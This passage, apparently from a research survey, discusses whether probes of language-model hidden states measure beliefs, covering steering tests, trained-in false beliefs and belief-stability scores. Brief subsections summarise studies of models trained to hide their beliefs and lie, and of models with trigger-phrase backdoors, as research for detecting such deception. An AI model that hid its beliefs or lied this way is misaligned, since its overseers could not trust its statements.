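| The reading is *false* and the output asserts the claim | Role-play, or going along with the user | A retrieval failure, or a probe that doesn't work in chat format | Ask for P(True) outside the role, and test the probe on ordinary facts in a chat |
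| Both change during a conversation | The model has changed its belief | The probe follows whichever answer the model keeps | Check the reading when the answer stays the same |

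## Testing whether a reading is a belief

A probe's high accuracy shows that a model's hidden states contain information that correlates with truth. Calling the probe's reading a belief is a stronger claim, because beliefs also cohere with one another and affect what their holder does. Philosophers have proposed standards for such a claim, and some of them can be tested experimentally.

### Standards from philosophy

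An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this doesn't work for a language model, which can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can inspect and edit everything inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth. They propose four standards for it, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

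*Accuracy* means that the readings are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer, since true beliefs should help explain why it performs well. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly assumes that the speaker is right about whether it's raining, but doesn't assume the same about monetary policy.

*Coherence* means that the readings roughly respect logic and don't depend on phrasing. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading.

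*Uniformity* means the same way of decoding works across topics. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently for every topic, but then nobody could read its beliefs about a new topic.

*Use* means that the model relies on the representation to determine its output, in a way that is appropriate for a belief. In one example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain instead of a newspaper or an apple. A researcher then shifts the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence of use. This standard is the hardest to test because the effect of a belief also depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs but produce different outputs.

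Suspended belief appears only in a footnote, which suggests adding claims that no model could reasonably be sure about, such as the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. The main test of a three-class probe should include such claims.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, had earlier asked when a model represents a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. She gives three conditions: the activations carry information about the property, the model uses this information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the last condition redundant for truth, since any representation of truth could assign a claim the wrong value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the condition as a criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation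 explain nothing by themselves. The condition still suggests a useful test for a belief probe, which should be able to detect a model's false beliefs as well as its true ones.

### Five criteria for a probe

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad combine these standards with ideas from machine learning into five criteria. The third column shows some of the concepts that they match to each:

| Criterion | Requirement | Related standard | How a probe could pass without reading beliefs |
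|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Accuracy on new statements from the same source | Accuracy, Harding's information | It follows something that accompanies truth in that source |
| Generalization | Accuracy on other subjects | Uniformity | The same stand-in for truth works there too |
| Selectivity | No label *true* or *false* for statements without a truth value | Harding's misrepresentation | It recognizes invented names |
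| Manipulation | Shifting hidden states along the direction changes the output predictably | Harding's use | The direction affects the output for another reason |
| Locality | The shift has little effect on unrelated words | Harding's misrepresentation | It affects all words of the relevant kind |

Selectivity matches Harding's misrepresentation condition only loosely, because the condition is about whether a representation can be wrong, while selectivity is about statements that are neither true nor false. The list doesn't include coherence, though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad plan to add a test of whether a model that classifies two statements as true also classifies their conjunction as true.

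The list also has no criterion for false beliefs. A probe that matched world labels perfectly could satisfy the first three criteria, even if the model believed that Bissau was in Congo.

### The sceptical case

The same two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, had earlier made the best-known case against belief probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and Contrast-Consistent Search, a method from Burns and colleagues that uses no truth labels. A short version of the paper, *still no lie detector for llms*, gives the model as LLaMA 30b. On a dataset of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's method fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the sentences contained "not". The probes failed to generalize even after some training on other negated sentences.

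Better training data can fix a probe's failure on negation, but the conceptual part of the argument is harder to answer. Researchers can only train or test a probe on statements they know to be true or false, so the statements have to be settled and unambiguous. For such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, including being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by scientists. A probe could track any of these instead of truth and still get a perfect score.

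More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the properties coincide in that data too. They diverge on questions such as whether string theory is correct or whether people have free will. Researchers would most like to know what a model believes about such questions, but nobody has labels for them.

Coherence doesn't show that a reading is a belief either. In a consistent story that places Riga in Estonia, "Riga is in Estonia" is true and its negation is false, so truth in the story obeys the same logic as actual truth. Contrast-Consistent Search rewards a direction for obeying that logic, so its objective doesn't favor actual truth over truth in the story.

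Adding a third class doesn't remove the problem, because a three-class probe could be sorting statements into those that common texts affirm, contradict or don't cover. Sorting them this way would produce the labels *true*, *false* and *neither* on all three datasets of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. A model trained to predict text may well represent what people would say, since this helps it predict.

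None of this implies that models lack beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have any. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth about many things because it helps them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt whether existing methods measure belief.

### What the evidence can answer

Some of the rival explanations now look unlikely to be complete. For example, plausibility, in the sense of text probability, correlates negatively with truth on negated statements about cities, so a probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements can't be following plausibility alone.

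Results on obscure facts are hard to explain if probes follow what most people would say. Most people have no opinion about who married a little-known politician, yet the probes of Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to such questions better than the models' output probabilities did. These results would also be consistent with probes following what some document says.

Common misconceptions are false but widely believed, so they can also help separate truth from popular opinion. The nearest evidence comes from the study of role-play, where false claims that people of a past era believed scored about 0.4 on a scale from 0 for ordinary falsehoods to 1 for truths. The score should have been close to 1 if the probe followed only what those people would have said, and close to 0 if it followed only what the model takes to be true and the model knew better. The probe may therefore follow a mixture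 of truth and plausibility.

The objection matters in practice only if the rival property differs from the model's beliefs in some situation where someone wants to use the probe. So it's best to test the probe on cases like those it will be used on, especially ones where a probe that tracked the rival property would give a different reading.

### The steering test

Accuracy can't show that a model uses the information that a probe reads. For this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad change the hidden states and measure the effect on the model's next words, which covers manipulation and locality together. For "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the procedure is:

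1. Cut the statement just before the actualized part, which leaves "The city of Riga is in".
2. Take the hidden state of the last remaining token, "in", at one layer, and add a multiple of the probe's direction. Then start again from the original state and subtract the same amount:

$$\tilde h^{\pm} = h \pm \alpha\,\theta, \qquad \alpha = d'\sigma$$

3. After each push, record how much the log-probability of the correct completion has changed compared with the unsteered model.
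4. Do the same for a random control, a sequence with the same number of tokens.
5. Take the difference between the two pushes for each completion, then subtract the control's difference from that of the correct completion.

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on the calibration statements, and the dose $d'$ is 1 or 3. If $\theta$ has length 1, the push changes the probe's score by exactly $d'$ standard deviations. Without that scaling, a probe with a longer $\theta$ would get a stronger push.

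Suppose the changes in log-probability are:

| Completion | Push up | Push down | Up minus down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | +0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Random control | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The push up makes "Latvia" about 35% more probable, since $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$, and the push down makes it about 39% less probable. The difference in differences is

$$\beta_3 = 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$$

The subtraction removes effects that the pushes have on all words equally. If both rows had a difference of 0.8, $\beta_3$ would be 0, and the direction would have no special connection to the correct answer.

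Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad estimate $\beta_3$ with a regression over many statements. They run the regression at each of the five layers where the probe classifies best and use the layer with the median result. To compare models, they divide $\beta_3$ by the residual standard deviation, which measures the variation the regression leaves unexplained, and take the absolute value. For example, if $\beta_3$ is 0.7 and the residual standard deviation is 1.4, the normalized effect is 0.5.

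### The pooled effects

The 16 models and three datasets make 48 combinations. This table gives the pooled effects, along with the number of combinations in which $\beta_3$ was statistically significant at the larger dose:

| Probe | Effect at dose 1 | Effect at dose 3 | 95% interval at dose 3 | Significant at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.068 | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 | 24 of 48 |
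| SVM, is-true | 0.253 | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.329 | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL, is-true | 0.350 | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 | 41 of 48 |

sAwMIL has the largest effect, but its interval overlaps so much with TTPD's that the order of these two means little. The effect also varies a lot between combinations, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.28 for sAwMIL. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad see the increase with dose as a sign of a valid effect. However, if a triple dose simply tripled every change in log-probability, the residual would triple as well and the normalized effect would stay the same.

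One problem with the absolute value is that it can't average to zero. With 1,000 statements and independent errors, a direction with no effect would still have an average normalized effect of about 0.05. The mean-difference probe's 0.068 at dose 1 is close to that, and only 7 of its 48 effects were significant. The larger effects in the table are well above this noise level.

Second, the absolute value removes the sign, so if pushing toward *true* made correct answers less probable, this would count as much as making them more probable. This is a particular concern for sAwMIL, because its is-true probe learns to separate the end of a true claim from earlier tokens, such as "in". Pushing "in" along this direction could make it look like the end of a claim. The model might then assign more probability to a full stop and less to "Latvia". This can't explain TTPD's effect, because TTPD trains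 only on last tokens. Publishing the signed effects would show whether it matters for sAwMIL.

#### Why TTPD steers well but classifies poorly

TTPD has nearly the largest steering effect, yet it does poorly on the three-class test and transfers worse than the probes with a trained third class. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that its direction affects the output but is noisy. Another explanation is that the two tests measure different things. Much of TTPD's low classification score probably comes from its failure to abstain on *neither* statements. The steering test leaves these statements out because an invented city has no correct country.

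A direction can also change the output without tracking any belief. For example, a direction that makes a model more cautious would affect its answers even if the direction had nothing to do with truth.

The result for the mean-difference probe also depends on the setup. Marks and Tegmark found that pushing along its direction usually changed answers more than pushing along the logistic regression direction. But their models judged whether a complete statement was true, while in this comparison the push comes before there is any claim to judge. The mean-difference probe came last here, but that doesn't show it would be worst in other steering tests.

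### Whether a random control is enough

A random control can detect a push that affects all words equally, but not one that affects only words of a certain kind. Suppose the push raises the probability of every country name. "Latvia" then gains a lot compared with a random word, so $\beta_3$ is large, but it gains nothing compared with "Estonia". The direction would represent something like "a country comes next" rather than truth.

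The control should therefore be a wrong answer of the same kind: another country, another disease or another noun. Even this leaves a subtler problem. A push can make the model more decisive, which favors whichever answer was already probable. Suppose the unsteered model gives "Latvia" a probability of 0.60, "Estonia" 0.05 and the random control 0.00001. Now let the push up stretch all differences in log-probability by 10% and the push down shrink them by 10%. Since $\beta_3$ is the change in the log-ratio between the two completions, the random control gives

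$$\beta_3 = (1.1 - 0.9)\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.00001} \approx 2.2$$

Using a wrong country, "Estonia", as the control removes most of this spurious effect but leaves $0.2 \ln 12 \approx 0.5$.

One way to remove the rest is to use prompts in which the correct answer isn't the most probable one. For example, the prompt could ask for a false statement, so that "Estonia" is more probable than "Latvia". A push that only made the most probable answer more probable would then favor "Estonia", while a push toward truth should favor "Latvia". Repeating the test with random directions of the same length would also show how large the absolute effects are when the direction has no particular meaning.

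Even with a better control, the test wouldn't fully establish use. It measures whether a push changes how the model completes a claim, but a belief about Riga should also affect the model's other answers, such as which currency it recommends bringing. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point with their umbrella example. A steering test could measure this wider effect by applying the push while the model reads a fact and then scoring the later decision.

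Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered only along directions for truth, so there is no steering result for the third class. If the is-neither direction represents a lack of support, pushing along it after "The city of Riga is in" should spread the probability across many countries. Unlike the steering by Lavi and colleagues, this test would separate a lack of support from a tendency to decline to answer.

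### Models with trained-in beliefs

Training a model to believe something false deliberately separates its model label from the world label, and it also changes what accuracy should mean. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy to reasonableness as a standard because truth is easier to check, but they note that reasonableness may be more useful for models trained on specially written data. For example, it would be reasonable for a model trained on thousands of documents that put Bissau in Congo to believe them.

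Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, use this approach for beliefs about people who use AI assistants. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on four sets of 12,358 synthetic documents each, such as news articles and policy briefs. The sets describe the same 1,625 situations but attribute different motives to most users: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals or simply getting a task done. The models came to endorse the account of users in their training documents, and their estimates of users' motives still differed after a system message stated that the models had been trained on false information.

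To read these beliefs from hidden states, Kumar and colleagues used Bürger and colleagues' method to fit a truth direction on Qwen3-32B before the new training. They fitted it on 354 statements about cities and 354 Spanish–English translations, together with their negations. They then applied the direction unchanged to the trained models at layer 49. In each model, claims from its own documents scored as more true than the competing claims, and the result held under negation.

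The probe never saw the new claims during training, so it can't have memorized their labels. All the models read the same sentences, so wording can't explain why their scores differ. Familiarity alone is also a poor explanation, because it should raise the scores of both a claim and its negation.

The result compares scores between claims, which doesn't establish that a model's own claims score as high as ordinary true statements. Claims about the motives of most users are also harder to verify than claims about the location of a city. And the result would be the same if the probe followed what the training text asserts rather than what the model believes. A researcher could test this by adding documents from a source that other documents expose as unreliable. A model that took the source's unreliability into account would not believe its claims, even though the text asserts them.

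Some evidence suggests that the new beliefs affected decisions. Kumar and colleagues had models play a game in which they could send money to another player and hope for a return, and showed them a record of exploitative behavior. Models trained on accounts of exploitative users sent a person $0.08 on average, but sent $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The training documents contained no such game, so the models were not just repeating them. The result shows an effect of the training, but it doesn't show that the truth direction was responsible. Steering the models along that direction during the game would test whether it was.

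Slocum and colleagues (2025) also studied implanted facts with binary probes. Such work can test whether a two-class probe follows a belief that training has changed, but not whether it detects that the model has no belief.

#### When the model hides its belief

Probes do much worse when a model has been trained to say the opposite of what it believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs, verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and compared four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that reads the reasoning. Across 31 ordinary models prompted to lie, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 models trained to hide their beliefs, both probes and the output classifier did much worse. The judge reached a balanced accuracy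 of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that show up in written reasoning.

Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Lie detectors classify replies as honest or dishonest, which is a different task from a truth probe's, so the drop doesn't transfer directly to three-class probes. But the drop shows why success on models like those of Kumar and colleagues is not enough. Those models stated the beliefs that the documents had taught them, so a probe that partly followed what the model said could have passed.

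It can also be unclear what a trained model believes. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models that misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears, and ask whether this is strategic deception or a conditioned reflex. The same question arises for a model trained to say that Bissau is in Congo. If the model repeats that sentence but still describes Bissau as the capital of Guinea-Bissau when asked about West African ports, a probe that labels the sentence *false* may be right about what the model believes.

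### A test for three classes

A three-class version of these experiments would need statements whose correct label is *neither* for one model and *true* or *false* for another. A researcher could invent a few hundred city names, pair each with a real country and divide the pairs into three groups. Three copies of a model would then get different documents about each group:

| Statements | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
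|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | *true* | *neither* | *false* |
| Group B | *false* | *true* | *neither* |
| Group C | *neither* | *false* | *true* |

Suppose "The city of Staakess is in Latvia" belongs to group A. Model 1 is trained on documents that place Staakess in Latvia. Model 3 is trained on documents that call this a common mistake and place Staakess in Peru. The names "Staakess" and "Latvia" appear together equally often in both sets of documents, so a probe can't separate the two models' beliefs just by detecting an association between the names. Model 2 is trained on documents that mention Staakess just as often, but they cover its football club and weather and give no information about its country.

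The probe should come from the original model and its ordinary training statements, and stay frozen, with results from a retrained probe reported alongside. The possible explanations then predict different readings:

- If the probe reads support, its labels follow the table.
- If it detects odd names, it labels everything *neither*. It is then right a third of the time and has an MCC of 0.
- If it detects unfamiliar names, it rarely outputs *neither*, since all three models have read about all the cities.

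The researcher also needs evidence that the training produced beliefs and not just a memorized sentence. One check is to ask about something the documents never mention, such as the currency a visitor to Staakess would need. Model 1 should answer the euro and Model 3 the sol, while Model 2 should have no basis for an answer. Because this check relies on the models' output, the researcher should also train a second set of copies on the same facts and then train them to give wrong answers about those facts. If the frozen probe's readings still matched the table on those copies, it would be hard to argue that the probe only predicts the model's answers.

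## Testing whether the readings cohere and persist

Beliefs depend on one another. Someone who learns that children are playing in water should expect them to be wet, and an unrelated fact shouldn't change that expectation. Researchers can test whether probe readings behave this way by placing other statements before the one they probe.

### How a premise changes a reading

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave Llama 2 and OLMo models a premise followed by a claim and applied binary probes to the claim. Some premises describe a picture that the model can't see. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" is followed by the claim "The children are wet." Other premises are facts that help answer a school science question.

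In most cases, supporting premises raised the readings and conflicting premises lowered them. This usually held even for probes trained on claims without premises.

The readings also shifted in response to text that should have had no effect. The researchers replaced each premise with random characters, replaced it with an unrelated premise, or kept it but called it incorrect. The table shows the average shifts for logistic regression on Llama2-7B, where 1 is the size of the shift caused by the original premise.

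| Claims | Probe's training data | Random characters | Unrelated premise | Premise called incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Claims alone | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| Pictures | Claims with premises | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Science | Claims alone | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Science | Claims with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The columns for random characters and unrelated premises count shifts in either direction, so they include random fluctuation. Even so, for probes trained on claims alone, a string of random characters shifted the readings about as much as a real premise did. Most truth probes are trained this way, including the three-class probes in the earlier sections.

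The last column counts only shifts in the same direction as the original premise, so a model that takes the text at face value should produce 0. The high values are for pictures, about which the model has no knowledge of its own. It therefore can't be ignoring the word "incorrect" because it knows the premise is true, as a model relying on its own judgment might with science facts. The probes may instead be responding to the topic of the description, whether or not the text affirms it.

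Schouten and colleagues also changed the hidden states of premises in Llama2-13B. When they moved an affirmed premise toward "false" along a probe's direction, the readings fell for claims that follow from the premise, by at most about ten percentage points, and rose for claims that conflict with it. So one sentence's position along the direction affects the position of the sentence after it. This is some evidence that the model uses the information, although the experiment measured the effect along the same direction and not in the model's answers.

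### Counting lost beliefs

Dies and colleagues test persistence with many statements at once. Their method, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), treats some *neither* statements as true and counts how many ordinary true statements stop counting as beliefs. The *retraction rate* is the number of lost beliefs divided by the number of true statements the model believed at the start. If a model believes 600 true statements and loses 150 of them, the rate is 0.25.

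In the prompting version, a model first judges each statement without any context. It can answer that the statement is true, false, or neither. Then it judges the same statement after a list of 100 fictional or synthetic claims. A belief counts as lost if the answer changes from "true" to either of the other options. These are the median rates across 21 models:

| Claims in the list | Cities | Words |
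|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, real-world spelling | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, fictional spelling | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The difference between synthetic and fictional claims is smaller for drugs. The order of the conditions stayed broadly the same with lists of 20 or 50 claims, and when the comparison was a list of true statements instead of an empty context. Prompt length is therefore not the main explanation.

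Most of the lists mix affirmative and negated claims, so they can contain both a claim and its negation. Lists of claims that are true in their stories can't contain such contradictions, and they cause the fewest losses. Contradictions may account for part of the difference between the two fictional conditions. But they don't explain well why synthetic cities have a greater effect, since random draws from the smaller pool of fictional cities should contain more contradictions.

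It's less clear that the models changed their beliefs. After a hundred claims about places that don't exist, a model may answer "neither" because the context suggests that every claim is about an invented place. Some losses may also be improvements, since the lost statements often involved ambiguous names or loose categories, such as "A violin is a string", which the dataset labels *true*. It would help to report how many answers changed to "false" and how many to "neither", because a switch to "false" for a well-known fact is much harder to explain as caution.

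### What the probing version measures

The probing version produces far lower rates, with medians below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for drugs and 0.08 for words. The two versions don't measure the same thing, so the lower rates don't show that the models' internal beliefs are stable while their answers are not.

In the probing version, the model processes each statement alone, as before, without a list of claims, so its hidden states stay the same and only the probe's training labels change. The original probe learns to separate true statements from everything else, and the new one learns to separate true and, say, synthetic statements from everything else. The retraction rate measures how far this relabeling moves the probe's boundary past ordinary true statements.

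Losses should be rare because the new labels add examples to the positive class, which should make the probe more likely to classify a statement as true. The totals across the 21 models fit this explanation. With synthetic claims in real-world spelling, the new probes lost only 0.8% of the true statements about cities that the original probes had accepted, and gained 63% of those that the original probes had rejected.

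The choice of probe also makes a large difference. As a control, Dies and colleagues added random vectors with roughly the same statistics as real hidden states and labeled them true. About 2% of the beliefs about cities were lost under sAwMIL, compared with 40% under the mean-difference probe. The models were the same, so the gap must come from the probes. Dies and colleagues attribute the mean-difference probe's instability to its reliance on class averages.

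Even the order of the conditions differs between sAwMIL and prompting. For cities, sAwMIL lost 271 beliefs in total when fictional claims were relabeled as true, compared with 97 and 112 for the two synthetic sets. Prompting showed the reverse.

A version of the test that measured persistence inside the model would put the list in the prompt and apply the original probe, unchanged, to the hidden states of the true statements that follow. If the readings stayed at *true* while the answers changed, that would suggest the list affected only the answers. However, the results on premises show that the probe would first need to work on statements in context.

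### Graded belief stability

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* uses three-class readings to give each belief a stability score. The score builds on two ideas from philosophy. The *Lockean thesis* holds that believing something means giving it a sufficiently high probability. Hannes Leitgeb's *Humean thesis* adds that the probability must stay high given any other proposition the person doesn't disbelieve. The score replaces this all-or-nothing requirement with a fraction.

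A calibrated three-class probe first assigns each test statement $s$ three probabilities, $\pi_T(s)$, $\pi_F(s)$ and $\pi_N(s)$. The largest one determines whether the statement is a belief, a disbelief or a suspended belief. Let $B$ be the set of beliefs and $X$ the set of beliefs and suspended beliefs together. The threshold is the support for the weakest belief:

$$t = \min_{s \in B} \pi_T(s)$$

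$t$ can't be lower than one third, because the largest of three probabilities that sum to 1 is at least that. For sAwMIL, $t$ ranged from 0.36 to 0.56.

For each belief $P$ and each other statement $x$ in $X$, the model then reads a sentence of the form "Given $x$, $P$." A second probe, trained on such sentences, estimates the probability $\pi_T(P, x)$ that the conditional is true. The stability of $P$ is the share of statements $x$ for which this probability stays above the threshold:

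$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{ with } \pi_T(P, x) > t}{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X}$$

where $x$ is never $P$ itself.

Take the belief "Riga is in Latvia", a threshold of 0.50 and five conditioning statements with made-up results:

| Conditioning statement $x$ | State of $x$ | $\pi_T$ of "Given $x$, Riga is in Latvia" | Above 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn is in Estonia | belief | 0.93 | yes |
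| Paris is not in Canada | belief | 0.88 | yes |
| Székesfehérvár is in Hungary | belief | 0.74 | yes |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | suspended belief | 0.56 | yes |
| Staakess is in Marbate | suspended belief | 0.41 | no |

The stability is 4/5, or 0.8. It depends only on whether each change crosses the threshold, so 0.56 counts as much as 0.93.

"Riga is in Estonia" isn't in the table because the probe reads it as a disbelief. If the model's belief about it were suspended, it would become a sixth conditioning statement. If conditioning on it then lowered the probability to 0.20, the stability would fall to 4/6, or 0.67. The measure is supposed to detect this kind of weakness, where a model holds a belief but hasn't ruled out a competing one.

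In the real data, such conflicts hardly affect the score. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 629 beliefs about cities has 1,212 conditioning statements, so a single conflict changes a belief's stability by less than 0.001. Almost all of the other statements are about unrelated places, and nearly half are suspended beliefs. Facts about Tallinn or Staakess shouldn't change a coherent reasoner's belief about where Riga is. The score therefore mostly measures how stable a reading is when irrelevant context is added, which is also where the binary probes did badly.

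Across 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median of the models' average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. Larger models were not consistently more stable. A belief's individual probability explained a median of 46% of the variation in its stability for cities, 39% for drugs and 47% for words. After accounting for this probability, the same statements still tended to be unusually stable or unstable across models, with median rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.31, though the shared statements and probing method may explain part of this.

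### A conditional with three values

Training the second probe requires a label for every conditional. The study uses a rule from the logicians William Cooper and John Cantwell:

| | $P$ true | $P$ false | $P$ neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ true | *true* | *false* | *neither* |
| $x$ neither | *true* | *false* | *neither* |
| $x$ false | *neither* | *neither* | *neither* |

If $x$ is false, the conditional has no truth value, like a bet that is called off. Otherwise it has the same value as $P$. This definition suits a test that also conditions on suspended beliefs, since an unknown $x$ doesn't automatically make the conditional *neither*.

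The rule also limits what the stability score can detect. Whenever $x$ is true or neither, the correct label for the conditional is the label of $P$. A probe that learned the rule perfectly would label "Given that Staakess is in Marbate, Riga is in Latvia" true. With such a probe, nearly every belief would have a stability of 1 if the world labels matched the model's beliefs. A lower score means that the extra words disturbed the reading of $P$, which could happen because the model's belief changed or because the probe is less accurate on longer sentences.

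### When three readings fit together

The readings for $P$, $x$ and the conditional come from separate measurements, so nothing guarantees that they are compatible. They are *coherent* if a single distribution over the nine combinations in the table could produce all of them. This is the case exactly when four conditions hold:

$$\pi_T(P,x) \le \pi_T(P), \qquad \pi_F(P,x) \le \pi_F(P)$$

$$\pi_F(x) \le \pi_N(P,x) \le \pi_N(P) + \pi_F(x)$$

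The top two conditions hold because the conditional can be true only where $P$ is true, and false only where $P$ is false. The lower limit on $\pi_N(P,x)$ holds because a false $x$ always makes the conditional *neither*. The upper limit holds because the conditional can be *neither* only if $x$ is false or $P$ is *neither*.

The condition on $\pi_T$ has a strange consequence. Suppose $x$ is "The children are playing in water", $P$ is "The children are wet", and these are the probabilities of the possible combinations:

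| | $P$ true | $P$ false | $P$ neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ true | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| $x$ false | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

On its own, $P$ has a 0.60 probability of being true. The conditional is true only in the top-left case, so $\pi_T(P,x)$ is 0.45. The estimated support for "The children are wet" falls, even though children playing in water can't be dry.

Ordinary conditional probability avoids this by excluding cases where $x$ is false. The three-valued version divides the probability that the conditional is true by the probability that it is true or false, which gives $0.45/(0.45 + 0) = 1$. The main stability score omits this division so that a shift from *true* toward *neither* can count against a belief.

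#### The weakest belief

The missing division causes a problem when combined with the threshold. Let $P$ be the weakest belief, so that $\pi_T(P) = t$. If the readings are exactly coherent, then $\pi_T(P,x) \le \pi_T(P) = t$ for every $x$. But a belief counts as persisting only if this value is strictly greater than $t$, so $P$ fails for every $x$ and its stability is 0. The weakest belief can get a positive score only if the readings are incoherent.

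The same limit affects other beliefs near the threshold. With $t = 0.50$, a belief at 0.52 fails if the extra words lower its probability by 0.02, while one at 0.98 can lose almost 0.48 without failing. This must account for some of the relationship between individual probability and stability. The concern is also practical, because the readings violate the condition on $\pi_T$ in just 2.1% to 13.4% of pairs, depending on the model and subject.

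*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* also reports a second estimate that includes the division. It computes the conditional probability from the outputs of a nine-class probe applied to sentences of the form "$x$ and $P$". This removes the guaranteed zero because $x$ can now raise the support for $P$. The second estimate ranks beliefs in a similar order to the main score, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81, but most of its values are close to 1. It also differs between "$x$ and $P$" and "$P$ and $x$", which mean the same thing.

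#### How coherent the readings are

Exact coherence is very rare. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs meet all four conditions. The readings usually fail because the conditional has too much probability on *false* or *neither*. The excess can be tiny. If the model firmly believes $P$, $\pi_F(P)$ may be 0.001, and a probability of 0.002 on *false* for the conditional then breaks a condition.

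The study therefore also measures how far the nine probabilities for each pair would have to move to become coherent, using the root mean square of the nine changes. The median distance across models is 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words. A distance of 0.05 could mean that all nine probabilities have to change by 0.05, or that two have to change by about 0.106 and the rest not at all. Changes of that size can push a belief across the threshold, so approximate coherence doesn't guarantee that the stability scores are accurate.

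The distances also look small partly because of how the researchers trained the probes. The training labels follow the three-valued rule, so they are perfectly coherent. If both probes predicted these labels with complete confidence, the distance would be 0 for every pair, even if the model had no coherent set of beliefs. The distance is smallest for cities, the subject that three-class probes classify best, which fits this explanation.

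A comparison with mismatched readings could show whether the coherence goes beyond shared class labels. A researcher could keep the reading for "Given $x$, Riga is in Latvia" but replace the reading for "Riga is in Latvia" with the reading for another believed statement. If the distance between the two readings stayed the same, the apparent coherence would come from the class labels. If it grew, the readings for related sentences would match more closely than their shared label explains.

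This test checks only one pair at a time, so a set of readings can score perfectly on every pair even if no single distribution fits all of them.

### Resistance to challenge

The best evidence that graded stability measures something about the model comes from a conversation test, which uses the model's answers instead of a probe. The researchers matched pairs of beliefs that had different stability scores but whose individual probabilities differed by at most 0.006 on average. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times without giving new evidence, using messages such as "Are you sure about that?"

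Let $u_0$ be the probability of the model's first answer and $u_k$ the probability of that same answer after $k$ challenges. The *movement* of a belief is the average size of the three changes:

$$M = \frac{|u_1 - u_0| + |u_2 - u_1| + |u_3 - u_2|}{3}$$

If the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.80, then to 0.90 and 0.85, the movement is $(0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05)/3 = 0.10$. Increases count as much as decreases, so a large movement doesn't necessarily mean the model gave in.

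The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, 10 of 12 for each subject. But the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. If there were no real effect, about one of the 36 intervals would be entirely above zero by chance, so 11 is more than chance would normally produce. However, the combinations aren't independent, because the models read the same statements and several belong to the same family.

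The differences in movement were also small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for words, or about one to three percentage points per challenge. With the second estimate of stability, 26 of the 36 differences were positive. The effect was weaker in base models, which is hard to interpret because these models are not trained to follow instructions or hold conversations.

Differences in the model's initial confidence in its answers would need to be ruled out first as an explanation, because the matching uses the probe's probability for each belief, not that confidence. Suppose that a challenge lowers the log-odds of every answer by 1. An answer at 0.99 then falls to about 0.973, while one at 0.80 falls to about 0.595, a drop about twelve times as large. If less stable beliefs also tend to have less confident first answers, this alone could produce the result. Matching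 on $u_0$ as well would test this, and the existing data should be enough to do so.

A high stability score isn't always desirable. The set of beliefs includes false statements that the probe classifies as *true*, and a model should give those up when it gets good evidence against them. Repeating the test with real evidence, separately for true and false beliefs, would distinguish well-supported beliefs from those the model keeps despite good evidence against them.

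### Separating persistence from insensitivity

A reading that never changes with context would look perfectly stable, so a good test needs premises that should change the reading as well as premises that shouldn't. Invented cities make such premises fairly easy to write, because a single sentence can supply the missing information. The table shows what three kinds of reading would look like for the statement "Staakess is in Latvia".

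| Text before the statement | Follows the evidence | Ignores context | Follows associations between names |
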